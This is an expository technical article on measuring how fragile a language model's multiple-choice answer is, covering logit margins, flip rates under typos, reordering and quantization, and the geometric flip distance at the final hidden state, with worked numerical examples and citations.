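# Distance to a decision flip: measuring how fragile a language model's answer is

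## How a language model picks an answer and what counts as a flip

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Given a question with a fixed set of answers, it computes a score for each answer and chooses the one with the highest score. The chosen answer may lead the runner-up by a wide margin or by almost nothing, but it looks the same and gets the same mark on a test either way. When the lead is small, a doubled space in the question or a switch to another graphics card can make a different answer score highest. This change of choice is called a decision flip, and the distance to a decision flip is the amount of disturbance needed to cause one. This matters to anyone who runs a model under conditions that differ from those of its test, for example as a compressed copy or with users who mistype, and wants to know which of its answers will stay the same.

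### From text to scores

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt one breaks into several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and reworks these lists layer by layer. The last token's list after the final layer is called the final hidden state. One more matrix multiplication converts it into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The models that Du, Khan and colleagues examined in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) have vocabularies of 32,000 to 152,000 tokens, so they compute that many logits for each token they write. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and is meaningful only in comparison with the other logits.

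A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Logit differences are measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 2.72.

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, with logits 6.0, 5.2, 2.0 and 1.0, and ignore all other tokens for now. Softmax gives A about 68% and B just over 30%. Now suppose B's logit rises by 1.0 and the others stay the same.

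| Option | Logit | Probability | Logit after the change | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 67.8% | 6.0 | 44.5% |
| B | 5.2 | 30.5% | 6.2 | 54.4% |
| C | 2.0 | 1.2% | 2.0 | 0.8% |
| D | 1.0 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 0.3% |

B is now ahead, so the answer has flipped. The original answer had a probability of 68%, but it led B by only 0.8 nats, less than the one-nat push given to B. The same push to C would not have flipped the answer, because C starts 4.0 nats behind.

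The decoding rule determines how the scores become an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token. Sampling divides the logits by a number called the temperature, converts them to probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Lower temperatures make the highest-scoring token more likely, and by convention temperature 0 means greedy decoding. At temperature 1, the model in the example would answer B in about three runs out of ten even with nothing disturbed. Those runs are not flips, because the order of the options has not changed.

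Studies that have to sample answers must work with frequencies. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) drew 20 answers to each question at temperature 1.0 and compared the share of correct ones with the share under altered conditions. They then subtracted the difference that resampling an unaltered prompt would produce alone.

### Scoring a multiple-choice question

Researchers usually study decision flips with multiple-choice questions because a single token can express the whole decision. The prompt contains the question, the lettered options and an instruction to reply with the letter only. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) describes the common procedure, which applies softmax to the logits of A, B, C and D at the point where the reply would begin and counts the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. The model doesn't need to generate any text.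 Each letter must be a single token for this method to work, and the letters A to J were single tokens in all the main models of *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026).

Some papers, including *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), apply softmax to the whole vocabulary instead. This changes the percentages but not which letter wins. If a fifth of the probability in the running example went to other tokens, such as a line break or the word "The", A would have 54% and B 24%. The gap between them would shrink from 37 percentage points to 30, but the difference in logits would still be 0.8. Probability gaps from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers normalised in the same way.

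Researchers can also score the text of each answer instead of its letter. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of three-option mathematics questions, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and adjusts for length, since longer answers would otherwise tend to score lower. For closed models it uses generated text, because the logits were not available. When *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, compared the two ways of reading an answer, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, while the interfaces for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5 returned none. Outsiders can count flips in a closed model by asking again under changed conditions, but they often cannot measure the size of the top answer's lead.

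### When an answer has flipped

A decision flip is a change from the answer the model itself selected earlier, so counting flips requires no answer key. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) shrank Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options, and counted every decision that differed from the full-precision model's.

The answer key is needed only to sort the flips. The change from A to B above is a flip from correct to wrong if A is the right answer, from wrong to correct if B is, and from one wrong answer to another if C or D is. The logits and the disturbance are the same in all these cases.

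*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced "flips" as a measure for compressed language models but left out changes from one wrong answer to another. Their first reason was that two models rarely match word for word in tasks with free-text answers, so nearly every wrong answer would count as changed. Their second was that users may not care which wrong answer they get. By their own figures, including these changes would have raised the count by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and by 43% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The second reason is sensible if the aim is to measure accuracy, but it has little force if the aim is to measure how firmly an answer stands, because a model that switches between two wrong answers is as unsteady as one that switches away from a right one. "Decision flip"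 therefore covers all three kinds of change: right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to a different wrong answer.

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model multiple-choice questions about images, then rotated the images slightly. Of 6,986 rotated cases, 390 went from correct to wrong and 262 from wrong to correct, together 9.3%. The selected answer changed in 12.2% of cases, so in roughly 3% the model switched from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points because the gains offset most of the losses.

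When the options are reordered, an answer counts as unchanged if the model chooses the option with the same content, even if its letter is different. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) asks each question once for every rotation of its options. A model that replies "A" every time has flipped, because A stands for a different option in each rotation.

Flips can be counted by token or by answer. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counts a flip at every position in a text where the highest-scoring next token changes. For a lettered question the token is the answer, so the two counts agree. In longer outputs they can differ widely. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in two number formats on the same programming problems, only 26.2% of the programs matched token for token, but 97.6% agreed on whether the code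 passed its tests.

### What can be disturbed

A perturbation is any change after which we compare the model's new answer with its original one. The change can be to the question's wording, the surrounding text, the order of the options, the model's internal state or weights, or the arithmetic of the computer that runs it.

A small change in wording can change a model's answer. In one example from *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 small edits to text, a question asks which item is not a form of precipitation. When "of" was mistyped as "off", the model's choice moved from wind, the correct answer, to snow. A human reader barely notices the typo, but it changes the sequence of tokens the model receives. Text around the question can also change the answer. Zhang and colleagues placed 10,000 tokens of random letter strings in front of exam questions, and some answers got worse while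 others improved. The order of the options can matter too. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of MMLU questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice at least once on 20% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%.

The remaining perturbations act inside the model. Researchers can alter its internal state without changing the prompt. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) modifies the output vectors of each layer, for instance with random noise. Quantization changes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, by storing them with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shifts every logit a little.

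Arithmetic is the least visible source of variation. BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit number formats, but they round differently. Du and colleagues found that switching between them changed the output of TinyLlama, a small model, on 59 of 100 mathematics problems under greedy decoding. The graphics card can also matter. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* reports that answers changed between devices when two options were nearly tied, and the study excluded every item in which the chosen option led by less than 10 percentage points.

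### Three questions and one vocabulary

Whether an answer is right, how near it is to changing, and how often it will change in use are separate questions, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. In the running example, the lead of 0.8 nats is evidence only of how near the answer is to changing. It does not settle whether A is correct, and Ok and colleagues point out that a model can pick the same wrong option under every ordering.

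Nor does the lead by itself fix how often the answer will change, because that depends on what the model meets. Du and colleagues put the typical disturbance that a switch of number format causes in a TinyLlama logit at about 0.026. Against that, 0.8 is some thirty times more than enough, whereas a rewording might well move the logits by a whole nat. The questions matter as much as the disturbance. Rounding Laya's weights to four bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on items like those of its training, and 21.4% on public benchmark questions, according to Khan and Tiwari. (Laya performs near chance on the public questions, so the contrast is probably sharper than it would be for a model that could answer them.)

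The literature has no settled name for the lead. Du and colleagues call it the top-two logit gap. Dutta and colleagues use "top margin", and *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which studies reworded French inputs, uses "top-two probability margin", both for a difference between probabilities. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), the "clean margin", also called "decision reserve", is the correct option's lead, whether or not the model chose that option. Wani and colleagues describe their margin in one place as the correct answer's lead and in another, where they give the formula, as the predicted answer's lead. The "safety margin" in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) is how far the final hidden state can move before the output changes too much, which is not a lead. Flips also have other names, such as "churn", which usually refers to answers that change when a developer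 replaces one version of a model with another.

The terms below keep these quantities apart.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Logit margin | Logit of the selected answer minus that of its strongest competitor |
| Gold margin | Logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor; negative when the model is wrong |
| Flip distance | Size of the smallest perturbation, in a stated space and measure, that causes a decision flip |
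| Flip rate | Share of items whose selected answer changes under a given perturbation |
| Accuracy under perturbation | Share of items the model answers correctly after a given kind of perturbation |
| Robust accuracy | Share of items the model answers correctly under every allowed perturbation up to a stated size |

In the running example, the logit margin is 0.8 whichever answer is correct. The gold margin is 0.8 if A is correct, −0.8 if B is, and −4.0 if C is.

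## The logit margin between the two leading answers

In symbols, the logit margin of a selected answer a is

m = z(a) − max z(b)

where the maximum runs over every other option b. The gold margin starts from the correct answer y instead:

g = z(y) − max z(k)

where k runs over every option except y. When the model is right, g equals m. When it is wrong, the size of g is the distance by which the correct answer trails the selected one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, call g the "option margin" and use it to find answers that are correct but close to changing.

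The margin is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Softmax divides every option's exponential by the same sum, so the sum cancels when we divide one probability by another:

p(a) / p(b) = exp(z(a)) / exp(z(b)) = exp(z(a) − z(b))

If b is the runner-up, taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives m = ln(p(a) / p(b)). In the running example, A's 67.8% is about 2.2 times B's 30.5%, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.8. Anyone with the two log-probabilities can therefore subtract them to get the margin, without seeing the logits. *MORABLES* reports that the answer letters were consistently among the 20 tokens that OpenAI's interface listed for GPT-4o, so the margin can be computed this way for that model.

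### What the margin guarantees

Suppose a perturbation moves no logit by more than ε, up or down. The worst it can do is lower the leader by ε and raise a rival by ε. Writing z′ for the logits afterwards, the new gap between a and any rival b satisfies

z′(a) − z′(b) ≥ (z(a) − ε) − (z(b) + ε) = z(a) − z(b) − 2ε ≥ m − 2ε

If m is greater than 2ε, the right-hand side is positive for every rival, so a still has the highest logit and the answer does not change.

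With a margin of 0.8, the answer stays A under any perturbation that moves each logit by less than 0.4. This limit can't be raised, because lowering A's logit by 0.41 and raising B's by 0.41 would move them from 6.0 and 5.2 to 5.59 and 5.61, which flips the answer.

The guarantee covers the worst case, and most disturbances are not that unkind. A sharper condition follows from keeping track of the direction of each change. Let d(v) be the change in option v's logit. The gap between the leading pair becomes m + d(a) − d(b), so they swap exactly when

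d(b) − d(a) > m

Whether the answer flips from A to B depends on how much B's logit gains relative to A's. Suppose A leads by 0.8. If A rises by 0.5 and B by 1.2, both have moved by more than 0.4, half the margin, but B has gained only 0.7 on A, so A stays ahead. If A falls by 0.3 and B rises by 0.6, B has gained 0.9 and takes the lead. Raising every logit by 3 leaves the margin and the answer unchanged.

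Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) state both results for quantized models in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*. They illustrate how far apart the two conditions can be with an imagined model that gives two options 51% and 49% before quantization, and 95% and 5% after it. The margin grows from 0.04 to 2.94 nats, so at least one logit moves by 1.45 or more, about seventy times what the guarantee allows. The answer stays the same because the movement favours the leading option.

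A third option can also flip the answer by overtaking both leading options. In the running example, C would have to gain more than 4.0 on A, which is unlikely, but if C's logit were 5.1, it would be nearly as close to overtaking A as B is. The answer flips exactly when some option gains more on the leader than it trailed by.

When the margin is very small, even a good forecast of the disturbance can miss the flip. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose among numbers, estimated how an intervention would change the probabilities of thirty candidates. In one case the estimate removed 88.9% of the error in the predicted distribution but still put the number 17 ahead of 15 by 0.110 nats, and in the actual run 15 won. The study picked this case because the answer switched, so it shows that such a miss can happen, but not how often. The estimate predicted the correct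 winner in 17 of the 18 contexts.

To apply the guarantee, we also need a value for ε, which depends on the disturbance. The next section covers how large a change to the input or the internal state produces a given ε.

### Top probability, entropy and calibration

A model's top probability is often called its confidence, and it is easy to take it for a measure of how firmly the answer stands. It leaves out how the remaining probability is divided. Compare two cases in which the leading answer has 50%:

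| Probabilities | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 49%, 1% | 0.02 nats | 0.74 nats |
| 50%, and ten rivals at 5% each | 2.30 nats | 1.84 nats |

A shift of just over 0.01 per logit could flip the first answer, but flipping the second would take a shift of at least 1.15. Even in the running example, a top probability of 67.8% among four options could mean a margin anywhere from 0.74 nats, if one rival holds all the remaining probability, to 1.84 nats, if the three rivals share it equally.

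*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) examined "near misses", questions that a model got wrong when answering in its own words but right when choosing from a list, in at least three of four orderings of the options. The correct answer was often a close runner-up in the output probabilities, but the model's confidence in its own reply, measured as the average log-probability per token, did not indicate this.

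The difference between the top two probabilities takes the runner-up into account, but it barely changes near certainty. With two options, a split of 99% to 1% gives a lead of 98 percentage points and a logit margin of 4.6 nats. At 99.99% to 0.01%, the lead is only slightly larger, at 99.98 points, but the margin has doubled to 9.2 nats, and reversing the answer takes twice as large a shift in the logit difference.

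Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the options:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. In the table, entropy and margin rank the two cases in opposite orders. The answer with ten weak rivals has the higher entropy because there are more alternatives to the leading answer, but no single rival is close. Entropy also depends on how much of the distribution one can see. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, computed it from the 50 most likely tokens at each step. A longer or shorter list would give a different entropy, whereas the margin needs only the top two entries.

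Margin, top probability and entropy overlap, but they aren't interchangeable. Yang and colleagues compared them by using each to choose the sample texts that a quantization program works from. A sample made up mostly of small-margin examples best preserved the model's decisions about whether a question had an answer. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, samples with fewer small-margin examples did better, as did samples chosen by top probability or entropy alone.

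Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns 80% probability, about 80% are correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by their top probability, takes the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports it for 15 models on MMLU. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an accuracy of 58.0% and a calibration error of 1.7 percentage points. The instruction-tuned version had almost the same accuracy, 57.8%, but a calibration error of 20.4 percentage points.

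No single margin can be calibrated or miscalibrated, and computing one requires no answer key. Turning a logit difference into a probability of being right does require one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) asked a model whether a proposed answer was true and took the difference x between the logits of "True" and "False". It then used 500 labelled examples to fit a slope α and an offset β in

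P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αx + β)))

The system withheld any answer whose fitted probability was too low, but the fit did not change the answers themselves. Calibration after the fact likewise does little to prevent flips because, as Yang and colleagues point out, adjusting the temperature never changes which option is highest. They also note that a model can have a large margin and still be wrong.

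### Why raw margins are not comparable between models

Dividing all four logits in the running example by 2 gives 3.0, 2.6, 1.0 and 0.5. The margin falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and A's probability falls from 68% to 53%, but A is still the top answer. Dividing any set of logits by a positive number preserves their order, so greedy decoding makes the same choices before and after.

A smaller logit margin doesn't necessarily make an answer more fragile. Suppose a developer halves every number in the matrix that produces the logits. This halves the margin, but it also halves the effect of a typo in the prompt, so one that used to raise the runner-up's logit by 1.0 now raises it by 0.5. The same typos still flip the same answers, and a margin of 0.4 in this model is as hard to overcome as a margin of 0.8 in the original.

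Real models seem to differ in this way. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied questions that models answered wrongly, and removed from the final hidden state a component associated with word frequency. This improved the gold margin by 1.07 logits more than a random change of equal size did in Qwen2.5-3B, and by 0.29 logits more in Mistral-7B. The edits may have differed in size between the two models, and the intervals around both figures are wide, so the ratio of the figures can't be used to convert margins from one model to the other. Still, a deficit of half a nat is clearly not equally hard to overcome in both.

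Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also widen logit margins. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured how Gemma4-31B distributes probability over the first token of its solutions to school mathematics problems. The tuned version gave the most likely first token 99.5% on average and the twentieth-ranked token about 3 in 10 million, a ratio equivalent to a logit gap of roughly 15 nats. The base version spread probability much more evenly.

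Raw margins from different models are not comparable without some measure of how far a disturbance moves each model's logits. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by working with ranks. They count an answer as fragile if its margin falls below a threshold, which they set separately for each model and task at the 10th, 25th or 50th percentile of the margins on a held-out set of altered questions. This identifies a model's most fragile answers, but some answers will fall below the threshold even if all of the model's answers are firm. Studies of rounding and compression avoid this by dividing each margin by the size of the disturbance. Even within one model, ranking answers by margin assumes that the disturbance moves the logits about equally on every question.

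### Which scores to compare

The examples so far have used four letters as the options, with one logit each. In practice, a researcher has to decide which tokens count as answers, and the margin depends on that choice.

The answer letter with the highest logit may not be the most likely token overall. If "The" had a logit of 7.0 in the running example, greedy decoding would write "The", however far A led B. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, therefore use two margins. Their "GateGap" is the best option's logit minus that of the best token that is not an option, and it is negative when the model is about to write something else. Their "ValueGap" is the gold margin among the options. They gave models a prompt that assigned words to names, followed it with hundreds of filler tokens, and asked for one of the words. In one version of the task, 65%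 to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and the amount of filler, had a positive GateGap and a negative ValueGap, meaning that the model answered with one of the assigned words but chose the wrong one.

The opposite failure can be hard to notice, because softmax over the options always returns percentages that add up to 100. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a reading question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers, given only a short note about the text, would answer correctly: 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. On 120 such prompts, the five numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ as Qwen3-4B's next token, because the model was about to answer the quoted question instead. In a larger test with three Qwen3 models, forecasts calculated from the five scores distinguished readers'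 successes from their failures no better than chance, with an average AUROC (the probability that a random success gets a higher forecast than a random failure) of 0.49. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the numbers received most of the probability and the AUROC rose to 0.62.

The margin can still be informative when the two answers have a tiny total probability. Guo and colleagues also examined a program that asks a model whether an answer is true and reads the log-probability of "True". On the three Qwen3 models, this score was no better than chance at picking out correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.50 on MMLU and 0.47 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, because it mostly reflected what the model would write next. Using the difference between the "True" and "False" logits at the same position gave 0.66 and 0.86, although the two words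 together typically had less than a billionth of the probability on MMLU.

Different tokens can also stand for the same answer. Llama 3.1 has one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front. *Mind the Gap* compared prompts that end in a space, scoring the bare letter, with prompts that end at the colon of "Answer:", scoring the letter with its space. The second method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 61.5% to 63.9%. It also moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at the top of the ranking, and raised the Qwen model's HellaSwag score by more than 11 percentage points.

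One remedy is to add up the probabilities of equivalent tokens, which gives each answer the combined logit ln Σ exp(z). This can change the winner. Suppose the bare letters A and B have logits of 6.0 and 5.2 as before, and their spaced versions have 3.0 and 5.9. The bare letters alone put A ahead by 0.8, but the combined logits are 6.05 for A and 6.30 for B, which puts B ahead by 0.25. Greedy decoding would still write A, since the bare A has the highest logit of any single token. The guarantee also holds for the combined logits, because if no token's logit moves by more than ε, no combined logit does either.

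### Answers longer than one token

When researchers score an answer by summing its tokens' log-probabilities, the difference between two answers' scores is still the log of their probability ratio, but it is less robust to changes in the logits than a single-token margin. Each token's log-probability is its logit minus the log of the softmax denominator. Both terms can shift by up to ε, so a five-token answer's score can shift by up to 10ε.

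*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) averages log-probabilities per token to correct for length. This can change which answer leads. For example, a two-token answer with log-probabilities of −1.0 each sums to −2.0, which is 1.0 nat ahead of a five-token answer with −0.6 each, which sums to −3.0. Averaging instead puts the longer answer ahead by 0.4 nats per token. The averaged margin is not the log-odds between the two answers, so it should not be compared with margins computed from sums.

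First-token scores can't be used to distinguish answers that begin with the same token, such as 17 and 15 in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, which both start with "1". If "1" is itself an option, its probability also includes every reply that continues to 15 or 17. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which studies how models pick a number from a range, multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that the reply ends there. It also reports each model's probability of giving a plain number at all, which ranged from below 0.0001 to nearly 1.

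The margin also depends on the number of options. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) scored numbered options by summed log-probability and lengthened the list from 5 options to 160. The gold margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the best wrong answer's, shrank steadily and in some settings became negative. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model the study examined most closely, the best wrong answer's score stayed fairly stable while the correct answer's fell sharply. A margin from a four-option test is therefore a poor guide to how firmly the same model would choose from a long list.

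### First-token scores and the written answer

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chat model's first-token scores agree with the answer it goes on to write. Six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families answered MMLU questions with an instruction to reply with a single letter. The highest-scoring letter was then compared with the answer in the full text, as read by a trained classifier. The two disagreed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. On opinion surveys the disagreement reached 66.2%. Many replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure" or refused to answer, so the letters were scored at a position where the model wrote something else. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 41.0% by its text and 34.9% by its first-token scores.

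The other paper, *Look at the Text* by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), found that written answers were also steadier than first-token answers wherever the two often disagreed. When the researchers shuffled the options, the entropy of Llama 2 7B's choices was 1.04 bits by first token and 0.68 bits by text. Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:", which put the letter at the third token, but reading the scores there helped only a little. A first-token margin could make models like these look more fragile than their written answers were.

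Newer models have the same problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's top token was a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Starting its reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" raised this to 99.3%, but the same opening raised Phi-4's share only from 10.7% to 41.2%. They also describe replies whose first token is a valid letter but not the model's answer, such as "A possible answer could be C". Formatting has a similar effect on larger models. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), putting questions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's own chat format raised the share of correct top tokens from 84.5% to 91.0%, and from 33.5% to 80.5% when the questions used symbols in place of English words.

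In the newest results, whether the highest-scoring option matches the written answer depends more on the prompt than on the model's age. When Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer reading questions directly, the two matched whenever a written answer could be identified. The same models answered the wrong question when asked for a forecast. In free-form replies, the first token may have nothing to do with the answer. Forcing the tuned Gemma4-31B to begin its mathematics solutions with its twentieth-ranked first token, about 15 nats below the top-ranked one, left the share of problems it solved almost unchanged. The margin therefore has to be measured where the answer appears, which may be thousands of tokens into the reply if the model reasons first. Guo and colleagues recommend letting the model continue freely from the scored position and reading what it writes.

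## How far the input or the internal state must move

The logit margin describes the model's final scores, but most disturbances enter earlier, in the prompt or in the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Predicting a flip from the margin therefore also requires knowing how much a given disturbance moves the logits. The flip distance accounts for both by measuring how large a disturbance must be, at the point where it enters, to change the answer.

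Write x for the thing that changes, r for the change, ‖r‖ for its size and k(x) for the selected answer. The flip distance is

D(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this definition for image classifiers and calls the result the classifier's robustness at x. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) also requires x + r to be a legitimate input, for example an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It counts an exact tie as a change of answer. Without that convention there would be no smallest perturbation, because a smaller one could always be found closer to the tie.

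The minimum has no value until we name the space in which x moves and the measure of size. The running example, with A at 6.0 and B at 5.2, has at least these four flip distances:

| What moves | Measure of size | Flip distance |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Largest change in any one logit | 0.40 |
| Logits | Straight-line (Euclidean) length | 0.57 |
| Logits | Sum of all changes, ignoring sign | 0.80 |
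| Probabilities | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.073 |

The first three numbers come from lowering A by 0.4 and raising B by 0.4. The last measures the same answer using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log-ratio of old to new probabilities, weighted by the old ones. *Unmask the State* (2026), a study of models that fill in masked tokens, derives the nearest tie under this measure. Only the winner's and the competitor's probabilities change, so A and B end up with just over 49% each.

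### The exact distance from the last hidden state

At the final hidden state the minimum has a simple formula. The model first normalizes this state, dividing it by its overall scale and multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight. We can fold those weights into the output matrix, which then holds one output vector w(v) for each token v. With u for the normalized state, and leaving out the constant that some models add, the logit is the dot product

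z(v) = w(v) · u

The gap between the selected answer a and a competitor j is then (w(a) − w(j)) · u. If u moves by r, the gap changes by (w(a) − w(j)) · r. For a given length of r, the gap shrinks fastest when r points along w(j) − w(a), and it then loses ‖w(a) − w(j)‖ for every unit moved. The two tokens tie after a distance of

D(j) = (z(a) − z(j)) / ‖w(a) − w(j)‖

The flip distance is the smallest D(j) over all competitors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the same formula for any classifier whose scores are linear in its input.

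The nearest competitor need not be the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up is 2 nats behind and its output vector lies 0.5 from the leader's, while a third option is 3 nats behind at a vector distance of 3:

| Competitor | Logit gap | Distance between output vectors | Distance to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 2 nats | 0.5 | 4 |
| Third option | 3 nats | 3 | 1 |

The internal state has to move only a quarter as far to flip the answer to the third option as to flip it to the runner-up. The runner-up's vector is almost the same as the leader's, so nearly any movement of the state shifts both logits by about the same amount and barely changes the gap between them. The third option's vector is quite different from the leader's, so moving the state one unit in the right direction closes its 3-nat gap with the leader.

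The choice of competitors therefore matters more here than it did for the margin. If only the four letters count as answers, there are three distances to compare. If any token counts, the nearest competitor could be a token far down the ranking. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens tend to have longer output vectors. A long vector will often lie far from the leading token's vector, which reduces how far the internal state must move to close a large gap.

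Dividing the margin by the vector distance also removes one objection to raw margins. Halving the output matrix, as in the earlier example, halves both the margin and ‖w(a) − w(j)‖, so the flip distance stays the same. Flip distances are still hard to compare between two models, because their hidden states differ in dimension and in how far an ordinary disturbance moves them.

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) points out that only the direction of the hidden state before normalization affects which answer wins, not its length. Normalization keeps the state on a sphere whose radius is the square root of the number of coordinates, or 64 for a state of 4,096 numbers. In a model that adds no constants to its logits, a flip distance of 1 on that sphere means turning the state by about 0.9 degrees, and a distance of 4 means about 3.6 degrees. The formula lets u leave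 the sphere, so it gives a lower bound for states the model can produce, but the difference is negligible at angles this small.

Two changes of equal length to a model's hidden state can affect its answer very differently. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this on ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. The output matrix stretches some directions of the hidden state strongly and others hardly at all. Xu replaced the state's component along the 5% of directions stretched least with an average from other documents. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

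Total logit movement counts every token in the vocabulary equally, but the prediction depends on a few plausible ones. In Xu's example, "cup" and "glass" might both be likely after "She poured the milk into the", and a small change in the difference between their logits is enough to reverse the choice. Xu found that a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates lies in the weakly stretched directions. The effect was uneven, with probabilities changing more than under a random disturbance in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model. A disturbance that barely changes the logits as a whole may still cover much of the distance to a flip, so the formula uses the vectors of the two tokens concerned, not an average over the vocabulary.

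### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Stable Is the Next Token?*, the ICLR conference version of *Beyond Confidence*, propose another measure for the final hidden state. Their Token Constraint Bound is the "safety margin" mentioned earlier, and its abstract describes it as the largest perturbation that the state can withstand before the dominant next token changes significantly. Its formula is

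δ = ε / √( Σ p(i)² ‖w(i) − μ‖² )

where p(i) is the probability of token i, μ is the average of all output vectors weighted by probability, and ε is a tolerance that the user picks.

The derivation starts from the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every probability with respect to every coordinate of the state. For a small movement r, the change in the probabilities is approximately the Jacobian times r. The length of that change is at most ‖J‖ · ‖r‖, where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. Requiring this product to stay below ε gives δ = ε / ‖J‖, and for softmax the squared slopes add up to the sum in the formula. *Beyond Confidence* sets ε to 1 in every experiment. Two probability distributions can differ by at most √2 (about 1.41) in straight-line distance, so a tolerance of 1 permits nearly any change, and the small-movement approximation is unreliable for changes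 that large. The values are useful only for comparison with one another, as is more or less acknowledged in the paper.

A two-way tie shows how the bound differs from flip distance. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and their output vectors are 2 units apart, each vector is 1 unit from the average. The sum is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and with ε = 1 the bound is 1.41. The flip distance is zero, because any movement toward one token makes that token the more likely one. The bound limits only the change in probabilities, and moving from 50–50 to 49–51 breaks the tie while hardly changing them.

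Ties among more tokens widen the gap between the bound and the flip distance. With a hundred tokens at 1% each, all 1 unit from the average, the sum is 0.01 and the bound rises to 10, but the flip distance is still zero. The higher bound suggests a more stable answer only because each probability is too small for a movement of the state to change it much.

The measured correlations are consistent with this calculation. *Beyond Confidence* compared the bound with the logit margin and with the effective vocabulary size, 1 / Σ p(i)², which is 2 for the two-way tie and 100 for the hundred-way tie.

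| Prompts | Correlation with logit margin | Correlation with effective vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|
| 309 diverse prompts | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| 360 prompts altered to give confident predictions | 0.62 | 0.08 |

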